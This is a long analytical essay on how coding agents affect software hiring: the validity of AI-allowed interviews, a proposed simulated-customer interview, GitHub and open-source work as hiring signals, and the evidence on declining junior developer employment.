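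When candidates bring their own tools, their scores can depend partly on what they pay for. The engineering-management publication LeadDev has criticised interview questions that assume candidates can afford Claude Code Max, a premium subscription to Anthropic's coding agent. The objection is serious, because a paid model beat a free one by a wide margin on the verbal test that Hickman and colleagues used.

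If the better AI tools don't go to the more skilled candidates, they add luck to the results, as in Cowgill and colleagues' model, and the employer learns less about each candidate. The interview also favours candidates who can afford the best model or whose current employer pays for it.

The simplest solution is for the employer to provide the model, as Google does with Gemini. Everyone then has the same help, and the employer can record how each person used it. But people work less well with an unfamiliar tool. Somebody who uses Claude Code every day may lose time learning Google's tool, while a regular Gemini user can start at once. An employer could reduce this advantage by naming the tool and giving all candidates free access to it for a week before the interview.

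Practice with AI is harder to equalise. Newton reports that candidates with very little experience of AI often struggled in Canva's interviews, even though they could code, because they couldn't guide the model well or tell when its suggestions were poor. Canva now tells candidates in advance that they must use AI and strongly recommends that they practise.

Newton treats this as a lack of judgment, which would be a good reason to reject someone, but it could equally be a lack of practice. An able engineer whose current employer forbids AI tools might learn to use them within a few weeks of starting a new job, in which case the company would lose a good candidate to avoid a little training. Jane Street seems to take this view, since it tells candidates they don't need a highly developed way of working with coding agents.

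Interview-preparation companies will probably reduce this gap for people who can pay, as they did for LeetCode-style questions. Exponent, Prepfully and Northeastern University have already published advice on Google's new format. Practising with a coding agent is at least more likely to help somebody do the job than memorising puzzles is.

### Do the scores predict job performance?

Canva is the only one of these employers to say that its AI-allowed interviews predict performance. Newton wrote in June 2025 that they provided "strong predictive signals", but gave no figures. The successful candidates described in the pilot were people who did well in the interview, so the description shows what Canva's interviewers liked, which may not be what makes someone good at the job.

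Neither the Jane Street post nor Rieseberg's gives figures comparing interview scores with later performance, and Mahmoud and colleagues didn't measure that relationship. The best indirect evidence comes from studies done before AI. An AI-allowed interview on realistic problems is a kind of work sample and can also be a structured interview, and Sackett and colleagues estimated that both methods predict performance fairly well. But candidates in those studies did the work themselves, so the estimates may not apply when a model does much of it.

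A large employer could now study whether scores in these interviews predict job performance. The first people Canva hired through the new interview have probably been in their jobs for well over a year. If the true raw correlation between scores and performance were 0.26, the average for work samples, Canva would need about 114 hires to have an 80% chance of detecting it. If Canva had hired only the top-scoring half of the people it tested, the correlation among those hires would fall to about 0.16, and it would need about 300.

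Google is in a good position to do better because it is still running a pilot. It could randomly assign applicants for the same jobs to the old or the new interview, then compare how well the people hired through each perform on the job. If the two groups did equally well, Google could choose the cheaper interview or the one candidates preferred. It would have to wait at least a year after the hires started to compare them, and a small pilot wouldn't produce enough hires to detect a modest difference.

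### An interview with a simulated customer

Laurie Voss, a software developer who has criticised coding interviews for more than a decade, has proposed a format in which the candidate gets two language models. One plays a customer with a problem, and the other helps the candidate build a solution. This lets the employer see which candidates fail to work out what to build, the weakness that employers such as Canva are trying to test for.

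Voss designed the proposal mainly for junior engineers, who have little past work to discuss. Voss thinks their job is changing from programming to "product engineering", which means finding out what users need and getting agents to build it. Voss considers product sense the most important skill, meaning the ability to work out the real problem from disorganised information. This often means questioning what the user asked for and uncovering constraints they never mentioned. Voss also wants to test a kind of intelligence that includes holding a whole system in one's head and spotting problems in it.

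Suppose the simulated customer asks for a button that exports the week's sales to a spreadsheet. The employer has told the model playing the customer, but not the candidate, that an accountant retypes those figures into another program every Friday. A candidate who has the second model build the button will finish in minutes. One who asks what happens to the spreadsheet will learn about the accountant and can connect the two programs instead, which also saves the retyping.

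This has some advantages over a human interviewer playing the customer. Every candidate can get the same customer with the same hidden facts, and the employer can keep a full record of the conversation and count how many facts each person found. Voss wants the interview to be structured, citing Sackett and colleagues' figures. It would also take only a few hours, so a startup that can't afford a large internship programme could use it.

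The format also measures how well candidates work out what a user wants but hasn't said, which models did badly in Cognition's tests. This protection may not last. Candidates could also copy the customer's answers to the building model, ask it for the next question, and pass that back. The candidate would then only be relaying messages between two models, much as Hume feared. The employer could prevent this by making the candidate interview the customer first, without the building model, and write down what they plan to build.

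A simulated customer may also be inconsistent. The same model can answer the same question differently from one interview to the next, so one candidate might hear about the accountant after a vague question while another has to ask exactly the right thing. An employer could check by asking the customer the same set of questions many times and counting how often each hidden fact comes out. If a fact comes out in nine runs out of ten whatever the question, the employer learns little about a candidate who finds it.

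Voss calls the proposal "my best idea so far" and doesn't present it as tested. A company could try it cheaply by giving the interview to engineers it already employs and comparing the results with their managers' ratings. Those engineers passed other tests to get hired, so the trial would share some of the limits of older validity studies, but the company would learn within weeks whether its best product engineers find more of the hidden facts than their colleagues.

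## Do portfolios and open-source work predict job performance?

There seems to be no published study comparing programmers' public work with their managers' ratings of them in a later job. Researchers have asked easier questions, such as whether employers value public work and whether people who have it earn more, and the answer to both is often yes. But an employer can value something that doesn't predict performance, and pay depends on much besides skill. Researchers also collected most of these data before coding agents made public code far easier to produce.

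A portfolio is a set of past projects that a programmer shows to employers. It can include personal projects and contributions to open-source software, whose licence lets anyone read, change and share the code. Outsiders can usually propose changes to an open-source project, and its maintainers accept or reject them. Much of this happens on GitHub, where a person's profile page lists their projects and has a calendar with a square for each day. The more contributions they made that day, the darker green the square.

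### What do employers look at?

Employers have used GitHub profiles in hiring for more than a decade. In *Why GitHub is not your CV* (2013), a developer complained that job adverts increasingly asked for a profile and that recruiters had often read it before getting in touch. Recruiting managers in Marlow and Dabbish's 2013 study of how employers used the site thought GitHub activity was a stronger signal of technical ability and motivation than a résumé, according to *Career Concerns As Public Good* (Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck, 2024).

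The managers mostly didn't read the code, though. *Visual Resume* (Kuttal, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that most employers in Marlow and Dabbish's study looked only at total activity, even though they said that the type of contribution and how a person dealt with others were important. They judged the quality of someone's contributions by the project's reputation.

Checking a candidate's open-source work properly takes a long time. To see what one person did in a large shared project, an employer has to open the project, scroll through everybody's commits, find the right username and open each change. To see how the person responded to criticism, the employer also has to find the discussion of each change. Even at two minutes per profile, checking the 1,700 people who applied for one job at Spotify would take about 57 hours. Kuttal and colleagues built a tool that summarises a developer's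 activity across several sites, but one of the nine people who tested an early version said that activity "is meaningless without quality".

Saha, D'Andria and Menezes (2025), in *The Open Source Resume*, asked 20 US hiring managers what open-source work they would want to see on a student's résumé so good that they would regret not interviewing the student. Seventeen wanted evidence of problem solving, 14 of initiative and 13 of teamwork. Many wanted students to have solved six to ten issues of varying difficulty, fixed something nobody had asked them to fix, and helped with documentation and code reviews. One wanted two examples of changes the student had revised in response to critical feedback.

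Each manager then signed a promise to interview three to ten students who met the criteria, for a total of 101 interviews. A promise to spend time on interviews is better evidence than an opinion in a survey. But Saha and colleagues don't report whether the managers kept their promises or whether any student got a job. Menezes works at CodeDay, a non-profit that helps about 1,000 students a year make their first open-source contribution. In the talk *No internship, no problem*, Egherman (2026), who also works there, credits CodeDay's programme with "proven impact on hiring outcomes and job performance". The research paper doesn't support that claim, because Saha and colleagues measured neither.

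### Do contributors earn more or get better jobs?

Many contributors think their open-source work helped them get hired. *Summary Analysis of the 2017 GitHub Open Source Survey* (2017) reports how important 2,033 people thought it had been in getting their current job. Of the 1,779 who had contributed before they got that job, 60% called it very or somewhat important. But most of them probably never learned exactly why they were hired.

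Pay is easier to measure than job performance. *Economic Incentives for Participating in Open Source Software Projects* (Hann, Roberts and colleagues, 2002) studied people who had worked on three projects of the Apache Software Foundation, whose web server ran most websites at the time. Apache suits this question because it has formal ranks. A newcomer starts as a developer. Existing members can promote developers to committer if their contributions are significant and consistent over time. Committers can change the code directly instead of sending changes to somebody else. There are three higher ranks.

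The researchers emailed contributors a questionnaire about their jobs and pay, and 325 people answered, 29% of recipients. They kept the 137 who worked in the United States and reported their income. Committers earned $110,000 on average in 2000, compared with $80,000 for people below that rank. People who had reached committer or above earned about 29% more after adjusting for education, experience and type of employer. The number of changes a person had contributed made no detectable difference in pay.

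The 29% is imprecise because only about ten of the 137 people can have been committers or above. The average for the whole group was $82,000, very close to the lower group's $80,000. *All Are Not Equal* (2013), a later study that followed programmers in three Apache projects for six years, found that higher rank was associated with up to 18% higher pay. People who helped manage an Apache project earned still more if their paid job was also in IT management.

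Hann and colleagues think employers pay for rank because it shows qualities that are hard to see otherwise, such as good design sense and the ability to persuade other engineers. This is plausible because committers earn their rank from people who have seen their work over a long period. An employer can check the rank in a minute, while reading 100 code changes might take days.

But employers may also be paying for a developer's influence in a project. Producing OSS's *Hiring Open Source Developers*, a guide to running open-source projects, points out that this influence is often as important to an employer as technical ability. A company whose product depends on Apache might pay extra for someone who can get its changes accepted. A company that doesn't use Apache could infer very little from that premium about how good the developer is.

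Developers also seem to use open-source contributions more to strengthen the signal from a college education than to make up for not having one, according to evidence in Orman's *Giving It Away for Free*.

The largest study used a change to GitHub's contribution calendar. Until 19 May 2016, the calendar counted only contributions to public projects. From then on, users could also include contributions to private projects, which are mostly work for their employer. Other people could see how many private contributions a user made each day, but not what they contained.

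Gupta, Nishesh and Simintzi (2025), in *Big Data and Bigger Firms*, linked GitHub records to the LinkedIn work histories of about 300,000 people in the United States. They measured each person's output by their private contributions before a change that let others see this output. They used a statistical model to separate each person's effect on output from their employer's, since staff at some companies make many small commits and staff at others make a few large ones. They then checked whether people with high output changed jobs differently after the change.

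People whose output was one standard deviation higher became 5.2% more likely, relative to the average rate, to move to a firm with more than 1,000 employees. This difference didn't exist in the two years before the change, and it lasted for at least three years afterward. Those who left smaller firms tended to get more senior or better-paid jobs.

The number of public contributions had no such effect, which fits the explanation, because employers could already see those. The study is therefore about work in a person's current job rather than open-source work. It shows that employers respond when they can see how much of that work a person does, even if they can't see the code.

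### Do they perform better once hired?

A higher salary or a move to a larger firm shows that an employer thought highly of someone when it made the offer, but not how well the person did the job afterwards. If recruiters liked busy GitHub contribution calendars, Gupta and colleagues would have found the same moves whether or not the calendars predicted job performance.

The results for small firms are better evidence that contribution counts reflected ability. After the change, small firms whose staff had above-average output grew more slowly, were more likely to go out of business, and had 6% less output, measured by public contributions. If the people who left had been ordinary workers with busy contribution calendars, losing them should have done less damage. This evidence is still indirect, since a small firm can suffer from losing any engineer who knows its systems.

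Promotion is closer to a performance rating, because managers decide on it after seeing a person work. Daniel, Zhao and Maruping (2025), in *Digital Skill Visibility and Job Promotion of Open Source Software Developers*, studied 269 open-source developers and found that those who made their technical skills visible online were more likely to get promoted. For interpersonal skills, recommendations from others mattered. But a promotion also depends on whether a post is free and on who notices the candidate, so visibility might help someone get promoted even if they are no better at the job. Because the study included only open-source developers, it can't show whether they do better than other engineers.

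University courses offer a more direct comparison, because teachers can see both a student's GitHub records and their teammates' ratings of them. Some measures of GitHub activity correlate with those ratings, but both come from the same project. An employer wants to know whether work on one project predicts performance on a different project with a different team.

Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review of selection methods for other jobs compared two ways of scoring applicants' past training and experience. When applicants described achievements that showed the abilities the job needed, and raters scored the descriptions, the validity coefficient was 0.45. When employers gave points for the amount of training and experience, it was only 0.11. The review's estimates were generally too high, but the gap is large. It suggests that an employer would learn much more from reading a few pieces of work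 carefully than from counting commits, as most employers in Marlow and Dabbish's study did.

### Good engineers with nothing to show

Most professional code is private. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck report that only about a fifth of contributions on GitHub went to public projects in 2021. An engineer who has spent ten years on a bank's payment system may be excellent but have an empty public profile. Automation Panda's *Judging Developers by GitHub Contributions* (2024), by an engineer without a full contribution graph, adds that not everyone has time for unpaid work outside their job.

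People also differ in how much spare time they have for open-source work. Duane O'Brien, then head of open source at the job site Indeed, told the code-hosting company GitLab that preferring people with open-source experience tends to favour men, who have historically had more free time. It can also filter out parents of young children, other carers, and people who work two jobs while they change careers. Maintainers have also accepted changes at different rates depending on the author's apparent gender and country, according to studies cited in *Chance, Persistent Advantage, and the Generative-AI Era in Open-Source Package Careers* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026).

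Defenders of public work reply that the alternatives are unequal too. Saha and colleagues cite a study in which only 35% of computing students from households earning under $100,000 a year had done an internship by graduation, while most of those from households earning over $150,000 had. Students don't have to be selected to contribute to an open-source project, but those who can't take an internship because of a part-time job may not have time to solve ten issues unpaid either.

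Gupta and colleagues have better evidence that visible work can help people whose résumés understate their ability. After the 2016 change, high-output people with less experience, less schooling or a degree from a lower-ranked university also became more likely to move to large firms. These people had jobs that used GitHub, though, so they didn't need to build a record in their free time.

Employers can act on both sides' arguments by treating public work as a reason to interview somebody but never as a requirement. Suppose 200 of 1,000 applicants are able, and 20 of those 200 and 10 of the other 800 have had ten changes accepted by open-source projects. An employer that interviews only these 30 people gets a group that is two-thirds able but misses the other 180 able applicants. O'Brien recommends assessing people without public work in another way, for example with a panel interview, code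 sample or take-home task, though a model can now write the last two. O'Brien also mentions paid contract work as a trial, which the software company Honeycomb has offered. A trial shows real performance, but people with a full-time job may not be able to do one.

### Activity for show

People also produce public work because they are looking for a job. Abou El-Komboz and Goldbeck studied 22,896 GitHub users who moved to another city between 2015 and 2021. About a third, 7,211, changed employers when they moved, and the rest served as a comparison group. The researchers counted commits to each person's solo projects, since an employer can credit these entirely to that person.

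In the 15 months before the move, job changers made 11.8% more commits than the comparison group, after adjusting for differences between the groups. (An earlier version of *Career Concerns As Public Good* put the increase at about 16%.) The difference was largest 10 to 14 months before the move, when people would have been preparing to apply, and turned negative after they started the new job. The extra work was mostly in web development and data engineering, and in languages associated with high pay. Other users seldom bookmarked or copied these projects. People who joined the largest technology companies showed no significant increase, perhaps because their other credentials were strong enough.

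Building a website to show employers isn't cheating, since the person still built it, and the effort may be a sign of motivation. But an employer who compares two candidates' activity calendars may be comparing someone who is job-hunting with someone who has been busy at work.

Some profile features are even less informative. Since 2022 GitHub has put badges on users' profiles for certain activities. Calefato, Quaranta and Lanubile (2024), in *A lot of talk and a badge*, followed about 6,000 developers and found that the badges generally correlated poorly with the skills and habits they seemed to represent. Only one of the five types they analysed was reliable, and it reflected how many followers a person had. They also cite a study which found that long unbroken runs of activity became less common after GitHub removed its counter of consecutive active days in 2016, so some users had evidently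 been working to keep the counter going.

Users can also fake activity. Git, the software GitHub is built on, lets people set the date of a commit, so someone can fill several years of a contribution calendar in an afternoon. This is harder in a project that other people run, because a maintainer has to accept the changes.

### What AI has done to the signal

Calefato and colleagues distinguish signals that only people with a given quality can produce from signals that anyone can produce. Lifting a heavy weight shows strength because a weak person can't do it, but anyone can wear a gym T-shirt. A finished personal project used to be more like lifting the weight, since a weak programmer would struggle to complete one. With a coding agent, a beginner can now produce a working program with tests and tidy documentation in an evening.

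Commit counts have also become less meaningful, as the fivefold rise at Anthropic suggests. Suppose one engineer used to make 10 commits a week and another 20. If the first starts using agents and reaches 50, while the second works for a company that forbids them, the first now ranks higher. Gupta and colleagues' result comes from a time when a full contribution calendar meant that a person had done a lot of work.

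Changes accepted by somebody else's project have lost less of their value as evidence, because a maintainer has to agree that the code is good enough. But a candidate can keep submitting changes until enough are accepted. If maintainers accept half of what an agent writes, roughly the share in METR's study, a candidate who submits 20 changes will have about ten accepted, which meets the standard many managers set in Saha and colleagues' interviews. The table extends the earlier example with more invented figures.

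| What the employer asks for | Able applicants who have it (of 200) | Others who have it (of 800) | Able share |
|---|---|---|---|
| A personal project, before agents | 80 | 160 | 33% |
| A personal project, if everybody generates one | 200 | 800 | 20% |
| Ten accepted changes, before agents | 20 | 10 | 67% |
| Ten accepted changes, with agents | 30 | 60 | 33% |

Those attempts take up maintainers' time. If 100 students each submitted 20 changes and a maintainer spent 15 minutes checking each one, the work would take 500 hours, half of it on code that nobody would use. Maintainers can't easily tell from the text of a change whether its author understands it.

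Some projects have already restricted what outsiders can send. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, who leads the widely used data-transfer program curl, announced that it would stop paying for reports of security flaws. Low-quality reports, many of them written with AI, had worn out the people who checked them. In the same month tldraw, which makes diagramming software, said it would automatically close changes proposed by outsiders. Such rules protect maintainers, but they make it harder for beginners to get the experience that some employers ask for.

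Teachers of open-source development argue that contributions are still useful evidence about a candidate. In *Open Source and Your Career*, slides for a New York University course, Klukowska tells students that issue reports, comments and commits over several months are better evidence of reliability than a weekend project. Klukowska also writes that AI tools are bad at fitting a change into a very large old codebase, though this is less true of the newest agents. The argument for a long record is stronger, because other people's replies to the contributor accumulate in public. An agent can write the contributor's side of those conversations, but an employer can ask about them in an interview.

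To measure how much a long record reveals, Ibrahim and Zaki studied 908,417 contributors to software packages, which are pieces of code that other programs can use. They scored each contribution by how many other packages came to depend on the project. They asked whether the same people kept succeeding, and whether that was due to something lasting about the person or to momentum, the temporary attention that one success brings to the next few projects.

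The timing of a person's biggest success was close to random. In the main analysis, the lasting personal factor explained about a fifth of why success continued, and momentum explained the rest. The personal factor's share is uncertain because records were missing for 2020 to 2022. When the researchers left out the measurements that relied on estimates for those years, the share rose to 35% in one half of the data and 100% in the other. The personal factor also includes being well known and working on popular projects, so it doesn't measure skill alone.

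Longer records were more reliable. The researchers split each person's projects at random into two halves and compared the average success of each half. The correlation between the halves was 0.29 for people with at least three projects and 0.53 for people with at least ten. The researchers advise employers to look for consistency over many projects and to give little weight to a single big success.

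To test whether AI had changed the pattern, they also compared the same 421 people before 2020 and after January 2023. The personal factor became somewhat more important, but by about as much as it had for an earlier group who had simply grown older. The margin of error is so wide that most of the personal factor could have disappeared without the study detecting it. The comparison also provides almost no evidence about coding agents, because each project needed two years to gather users and the data ended in September 2025, so the most recent projects began in September 2023. Repeating the study with later projects will be difficult, because GitHub removed the names of commit authors from its public activity feed in October 2025.

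## Is AI changing who gets hired?

US employers have hired fewer young software engineers since late 2022, while the number of older ones has kept growing. AI is probably one of the causes, but economists disagree about how much of the decline it explains, and the decline began before models could do much of a beginner's job. Some people in the industry think employers can also no longer tell which beginners are good. Employers can rely instead on internships, trials, referrals or the candidate's university, but each of these leaves out many able people.

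### How far has junior hiring fallen?

The best-known evidence comes from a Stanford University study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026). It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many US employers, to follow the same firms, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees, every month from January 2021 to June 2026. The study sorts occupations into five groups by how much of the work a language model could affect, and software development is in the most exposed group.

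Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the other three. The exposed jobs therefore employ 19% fewer young people than if they had grown like the other three. The gap was 15% in July 2025. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

The 19% covers all exposed jobs, including customer service, not just programming. For software developers aged 22 to 25, people usually quote a fall in employment of nearly 20% from the peak in late 2022. Sivan dates this fall to between October 2022 and July 2025, so the figure is more than a year old. In July 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* still showed large declines for developers of that age, modest declines for the next-youngest groups, and growth for the rest.

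Most of this decline happened without layoffs. People leave the 22-to-25 group when they turn 26, so the group shrinks if employers stop replacing them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that since 2022, young people in jobs exposed to AI have become less likely to leave their employer, but hiring of young people has fallen more in those jobs than in others.

Large technology companies have cut entry-level hiring the most. According to Startup Fortune's *Big Tech Quietly Stopped Hiring Junior Coders, and the Data Proves It* (2026), the venture capital firm SignalFire found that 12 of them, including Alphabet, Meta and Amazon, hired about 65% fewer new graduates and other entry-level staff than in 2019.

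Job adverts have also shifted towards experienced people, though one popular figure may overstate the shift. Voss cites a recruiter's estimate that senior roles made up 71% of the growth in software job postings between May 2025 and May 2026. Suppose postings rose from 1,000, of which 600 were senior, to 1,100. If 71 of the extra 100 were senior, the senior share would rise only from 60% to 61%, and junior postings could have grown too.

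In *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger (2025) tested more directly whether AI favours senior staff, using résumés and job postings from about 285,000 US firms. They counted a firm as an adopter if it advertised for people to build generative AI into its work. From early 2023, junior employment at the adopters fell compared with other firms, while senior employment kept rising. The juniors' decline came from slower hiring and was largest in the occupations most exposed to AI. But the adopters may have had other reasons to hire fewer juniors, since firms that adopt AI early differ from others in many ways and the decline began before coding agents came into wide use.

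### Anthropic's own hiring

An Anthropic study of its own staff by Wilmers and colleagues, quoted in Token Runner's *The Missing Junior* (2026), found that the junior share of technical hires had fallen from 27% to 9% since early 2025. Voss calls these hires engineers, but the figure covers all technical hires. The junior share of existing technical staff fell from 21% to 14%.

The company also tripled in size, so a smaller share doesn't necessarily mean fewer juniors. If its technical staff tripled too, the number of juniors would have doubled. For every 100 technical staff it started with, 21 of them junior, it would have ended up with 300, 42 of them junior.

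According to 华尔街见闻, about a third of machine-learning managers and a fifth of software engineering managers at Anthropic said in an April 2026 survey that they had hired fewer people because they used AI. People in the core technical departments began discussing lower demand for juniors in January 2026, and postings for juniors had fallen especially sharply since the previous month. The share of juniors was already falling by then, so something other than AI may have caused the early part of the decline.

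Anthropic also sells the agents that it credits with the change. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Report on AI and Hiring Draws Doubt* (2026) reports that researchers quoted by the Guardian questioned the motives behind the study and its framing, shortly before the company's expected stock market listing. Anthropic gains if investors believe that its product can do the work of employees. The figures may still be right, but they come from a single, unusual employer.

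### Could something else explain the fall?

Interest rates are the most common explanation other than AI. The US central bank raised its rate from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% the following year. Software companies often spend money for years before they make any, and higher rates make those future profits worth less today. A profit of $100 in ten years is worth about $90 now at a rate of 1%, but about $61 at 5%. Companies therefore had good reason to hire fewer people just before ChatGPT arrived.

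Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested this and several other explanations by comparing young people's employment in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations. For the table, they adjusted the gap for occupational characteristics. The last column is a rough 95% range based on their standard errors.

| Adjusted for | Gap in employment growth, ages 22–25 | Rough range |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −18 points | −25 to −11 |
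| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18 points | −26 to −10 |
| Remote work | −15 points | −24 to −6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9 points | −20 to +1 |
| All three | −8 points | −19 to +3 |

Adjusting for interest rates hardly changes the gap, but the researchers acknowledge that their adjustment may not capture how the 2022 rate rises affected office work. It uses each occupation's sensitivity to rates before 2020, when rate changes mostly affected industries that make goods, such as construction. Timing is stronger evidence against rates as the cause, because the gap has kept widening since rates peaked and began to fall. *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026) concludes that rates are not a good explanation for the disproportionate fall in entry-level hiring.

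Education matters more because exposed jobs are mostly graduate jobs, so the data can't easily separate the effect of AI from anything else that hurt young graduates, such as disrupted schooling during the pandemic. But adjusting for education could hide a real effect of AI, because models are especially good at the written, formal knowledge that universities teach. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore treat the estimates with and without this adjustment as a range. With all three adjustments, the gap could be zero.

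Over-hiring in 2021 and 2022 explains some of the fall. Early in the pandemic, the most exposed occupations grew about 13 points faster than the least exposed ones, and the gap then fell by about 30 points. The first 13 points, lost by November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 took the most exposed occupations below their pre-pandemic level relative to the least exposed. SignalFire's comparison also suggests that the fall went beyond reversing the boom, because its baseline is 2019, before the boom began.

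A change in tax law also made programmers more expensive. From 2022, US companies had to spread the deduction for software development over five years instead of deducting the full cost in the year they paid for it. Before the change, a startup that earned $1 million and spent $1 million on programmers owed no tax, because it made no profit. Afterwards, it could deduct only $100,000 of that spending in the first year, so it owed $189,000 at a tax rate of 21%.

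There are two good reasons to doubt the tax explanation. The rule made senior developers more expensive too, but their numbers grew. In July 2025, Congress restored the immediate deduction for work done in the United States, but the gap for exposed jobs kept widening for at least another year. Brynjolfsson and colleagues make a weaker argument, that the gap remains when they leave out technology firms and computer occupations. This shows that something else affected bank clerks and customer service staff, but the tax rule could still have reduced hiring of programmers.

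Remote work and outsourcing are harder to rule out. If a job can be done from home, a company can often move it to a cheaper country, and beginners learn less when they rarely meet their colleagues. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) used online profiles and job postings and found that remote work accounted for much of the apparent link between AI and junior hiring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this with payroll data. They also found a similar gap in jobs that can't be done from home, but this is weak evidence about software development, which can be done remotely.

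A shortage of graduates is an unlikely cause, because those now looking for their first job started university when computing was one of the fastest-growing subjects. Enrolment has fallen since then. *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (Business Standard, 2026) reports US college data from the National Student Clearinghouse. Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science fell by more than 12% in autumn 2026 and by 18% over two years, so it fell faster in the second year. Graduate enrolment fell by 27% over the same two years. Worries about jobs probably explain much of the undergraduate fall, but visa rules may explain some of the graduate fall, because many graduate students come from abroad.

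### Studies that find little effect

In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025) surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations, including software development, about their use of chatbots and linked the answers to official records of pay and hours. Two years after ChatGPT's release, they found no significant effect on either, and could rule out average effects of more than a percent or two. Their data predate the spread of coding agents, and most of the people in the sample already had jobs, so a fall in hiring would not show up in their pay.

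Anthropic's own economists have also found little sign of job losses. In a March 2026 paper, Massenkoff and McCrory found no systematic rise in unemployment in the occupations where people use Claude most, but tentative signs of slower hiring of people aged 22 to 25, TechInformed reports. McCrory wrote in Fortune (2026) that AI had not significantly affected the US labour market so far. The unemployment rate was 4.2% in June.

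These results fit with the Stanford study because the group it found to be affected is small. When ChatGPT came out, workers aged 22 to 25 held 7.4% of the jobs in ADP's sample. About 57% of those jobs, or about 4% of the sample, were in the two groups most exposed to AI. Even if AI caused the whole employment gap between the young workers in those two groups and other young workers, it would have removed less than 1% of the jobs in the sample.

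The more serious doubt is whether ADP's clients are typical. Between 2022 and 2024 the gap was 13 points in ADP's data but only 2 points in a large government survey, too small to distinguish from zero. The two sources agreed more closely for professional, information and financial services, at 23 and 21 points. Most software companies belong to that sector, so the Stanford result is more trustworthy for programmers than for the economy as a whole. *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), the researchers' own summary, reports that estimates adjusted for each firm's overall hiring point the same way but now depend more on the method of calculation.

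The evidence that AI is affecting hiring is stronger for the last two years than for earlier ones. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab reports that, with the fullest set of adjustments, the decline in occupations exposed to AI became statistically significant only in 2024, and that earlier declines probably had other causes. Voss dates the collapse in junior hiring to about 2023 and thinks AI was probably responsible, but higher interest rates and the end of the boom better explain that first year.

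### Can employers no longer judge beginners?

Voss thinks a big cause of the collapse is that employers can't tell which juniors will be good at the new kind of job. Coding tests have lost much of their value, and experienced engineers at least have a work history to discuss. Herval Freire of maestro.dev reached a similar view in 2025 after about 20 interviews in which every candidate seemed to be cheating, and told Gergely that any hire was now "essentially a coin toss".

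Hiring numbers can't show whether Voss is right, because a fall in demand alone would look the same. For a hypothetical junior engineer who costs an employer $90,000 a year, the table compares what happens when tests stop working with what happens when agents take over much of a junior's work. The 34% is the able share from the earlier example in which some candidates secretly use AI.

| Situation | Value of an able junior | Value of a weaker one | Able share of those who pass | Average value | Hires from those who pass? | Hires someone proven able? |
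|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | $160,000 | $40,000 | 50% | $100,000 | Yes | Yes |
| Tests stop working | $160,000 | $40,000 | 34% | $81,000 | No | Yes |
| Agents do the work | $85,000 | $20,000 | 50% | $53,000 | No | No |

The two explanations differ only in the last column. If the problem is judging ability, employers will still want beginners whose ability they can be sure of. Employers know their own former interns well, so they could compare how often they offer jobs to them and to unknown graduates. If offers to interns held steady while offers to unknown graduates fell sharply, that would support Voss. Researchers could also check whether companies that returned to in-person interviews then hired more juniors than similar companies that didn't. The best test would be an experiment in which beginners take a supervised exam and employers see the results of a randomly chosen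 half. If employers hired more of that half, they must have lacked information.

Nobody seems to have published any of these comparisons. The indirect evidence mostly suggests that demand has fallen. Young customer service workers, whose employers never relied on coding tests, have lost jobs in much the same way as young developers. The decline also began before the hidden assistants of 2025. The surveyed managers at Anthropic attributed their lower hiring to using AI in their work.

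Some evidence supports Voss, though. When Anthropic's take-home task still worked, it gave the company the confidence to hire performance engineers straight from university. Most of Mahmoud and colleagues' respondents also found candidates harder to judge because of AI, although the survey didn't ask whether they hired fewer beginners as a result. The problem also affects senior hiring, where a work history helps only if it is true. Freire was hiring a lead engineer, and the data engineer whom the remote company dismissed had a senior job.

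### Internships, trials and probation

Some employers now hire many beginners for a short time and keep the good ones. Voss reports that the online shopping company Shopify increased its internship programme from about 100 people a year to over 1,000, and that Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, set a goal of 1,111 interns for 2026. Both companies still see value in beginners, which suggests that AI agents have not made juniors worthless. They may also want young people who already use AI well, or cheap labour.

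An internship lets an employer watch someone do the real job, with AI, for months. Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 review covered a similar method, the job tryout, in which employers took people on with little screening and judged them after six to eight months. Tryouts had a validity coefficient of 0.44 for predicting job performance, compared with 0.51 for structured interviews, though the review's figures were generally too high. Schmidt and Hunter's explanation for the surprisingly low figure for tryouts was that supervisors are reluctant to dismiss people whose work is only slightly below standard.

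Internships also need good selection at the start. Suppose each internship costs $30,000 in pay and supervision. If the employer picks interns at random from a pool where 20% are able, it needs five on average to find one able engineer, which costs $150,000. If a weakened test raises the share of able interns to 34%, the cost falls to about $88,000. With the pre-AI test, it would be $60,000.

The income gap in the figures cited by Saha and colleagues suggests that students who need to earn money elsewhere often can't take an internship. Most internship programmes are also only for current students, so they exclude people who taught themselves or are changing careers in their thirties.

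Pallais (2014), in *Inefficient Hiring in Entry-Level Labor Markets*, has the best evidence on how a first job affects a beginner. Pallais hired 952 randomly chosen workers for short data-entry jobs on an online marketplace and posted public ratings of their work, some more detailed than others. The workers who got these jobs did better in the marketplace afterwards than similar applicants who didn't, and detailed ratings helped more. Pallais chose them at random, so greater ability doesn't explain the difference. Other employers had been passing over good workers because those workers had no record.

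Pallais also explains why employers don't fix this themselves. The firm that gives a beginner a first job pays for the supervision and takes the risk, but once the person has a good record, any competitor can hire them. Voss describes the same problem in software, where every company would rather another one trained the juniors. Data entry is far simpler than engineering, though, and a few hours of work show much more about a typist than about a programmer.

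Some remote companies give candidates a paid trial week before making an offer. Gergely reports that AI tools seem not to have disrupted hiring at these companies, but gives no figures. Freire is sceptical because a weak engineer could use AI to produce acceptable code for a week or even a month, and fail only on reaching a problem the assistant couldn't fix. An employer could partly address this by giving the candidate an unclear problem on the first day and asking them to explain their choices.

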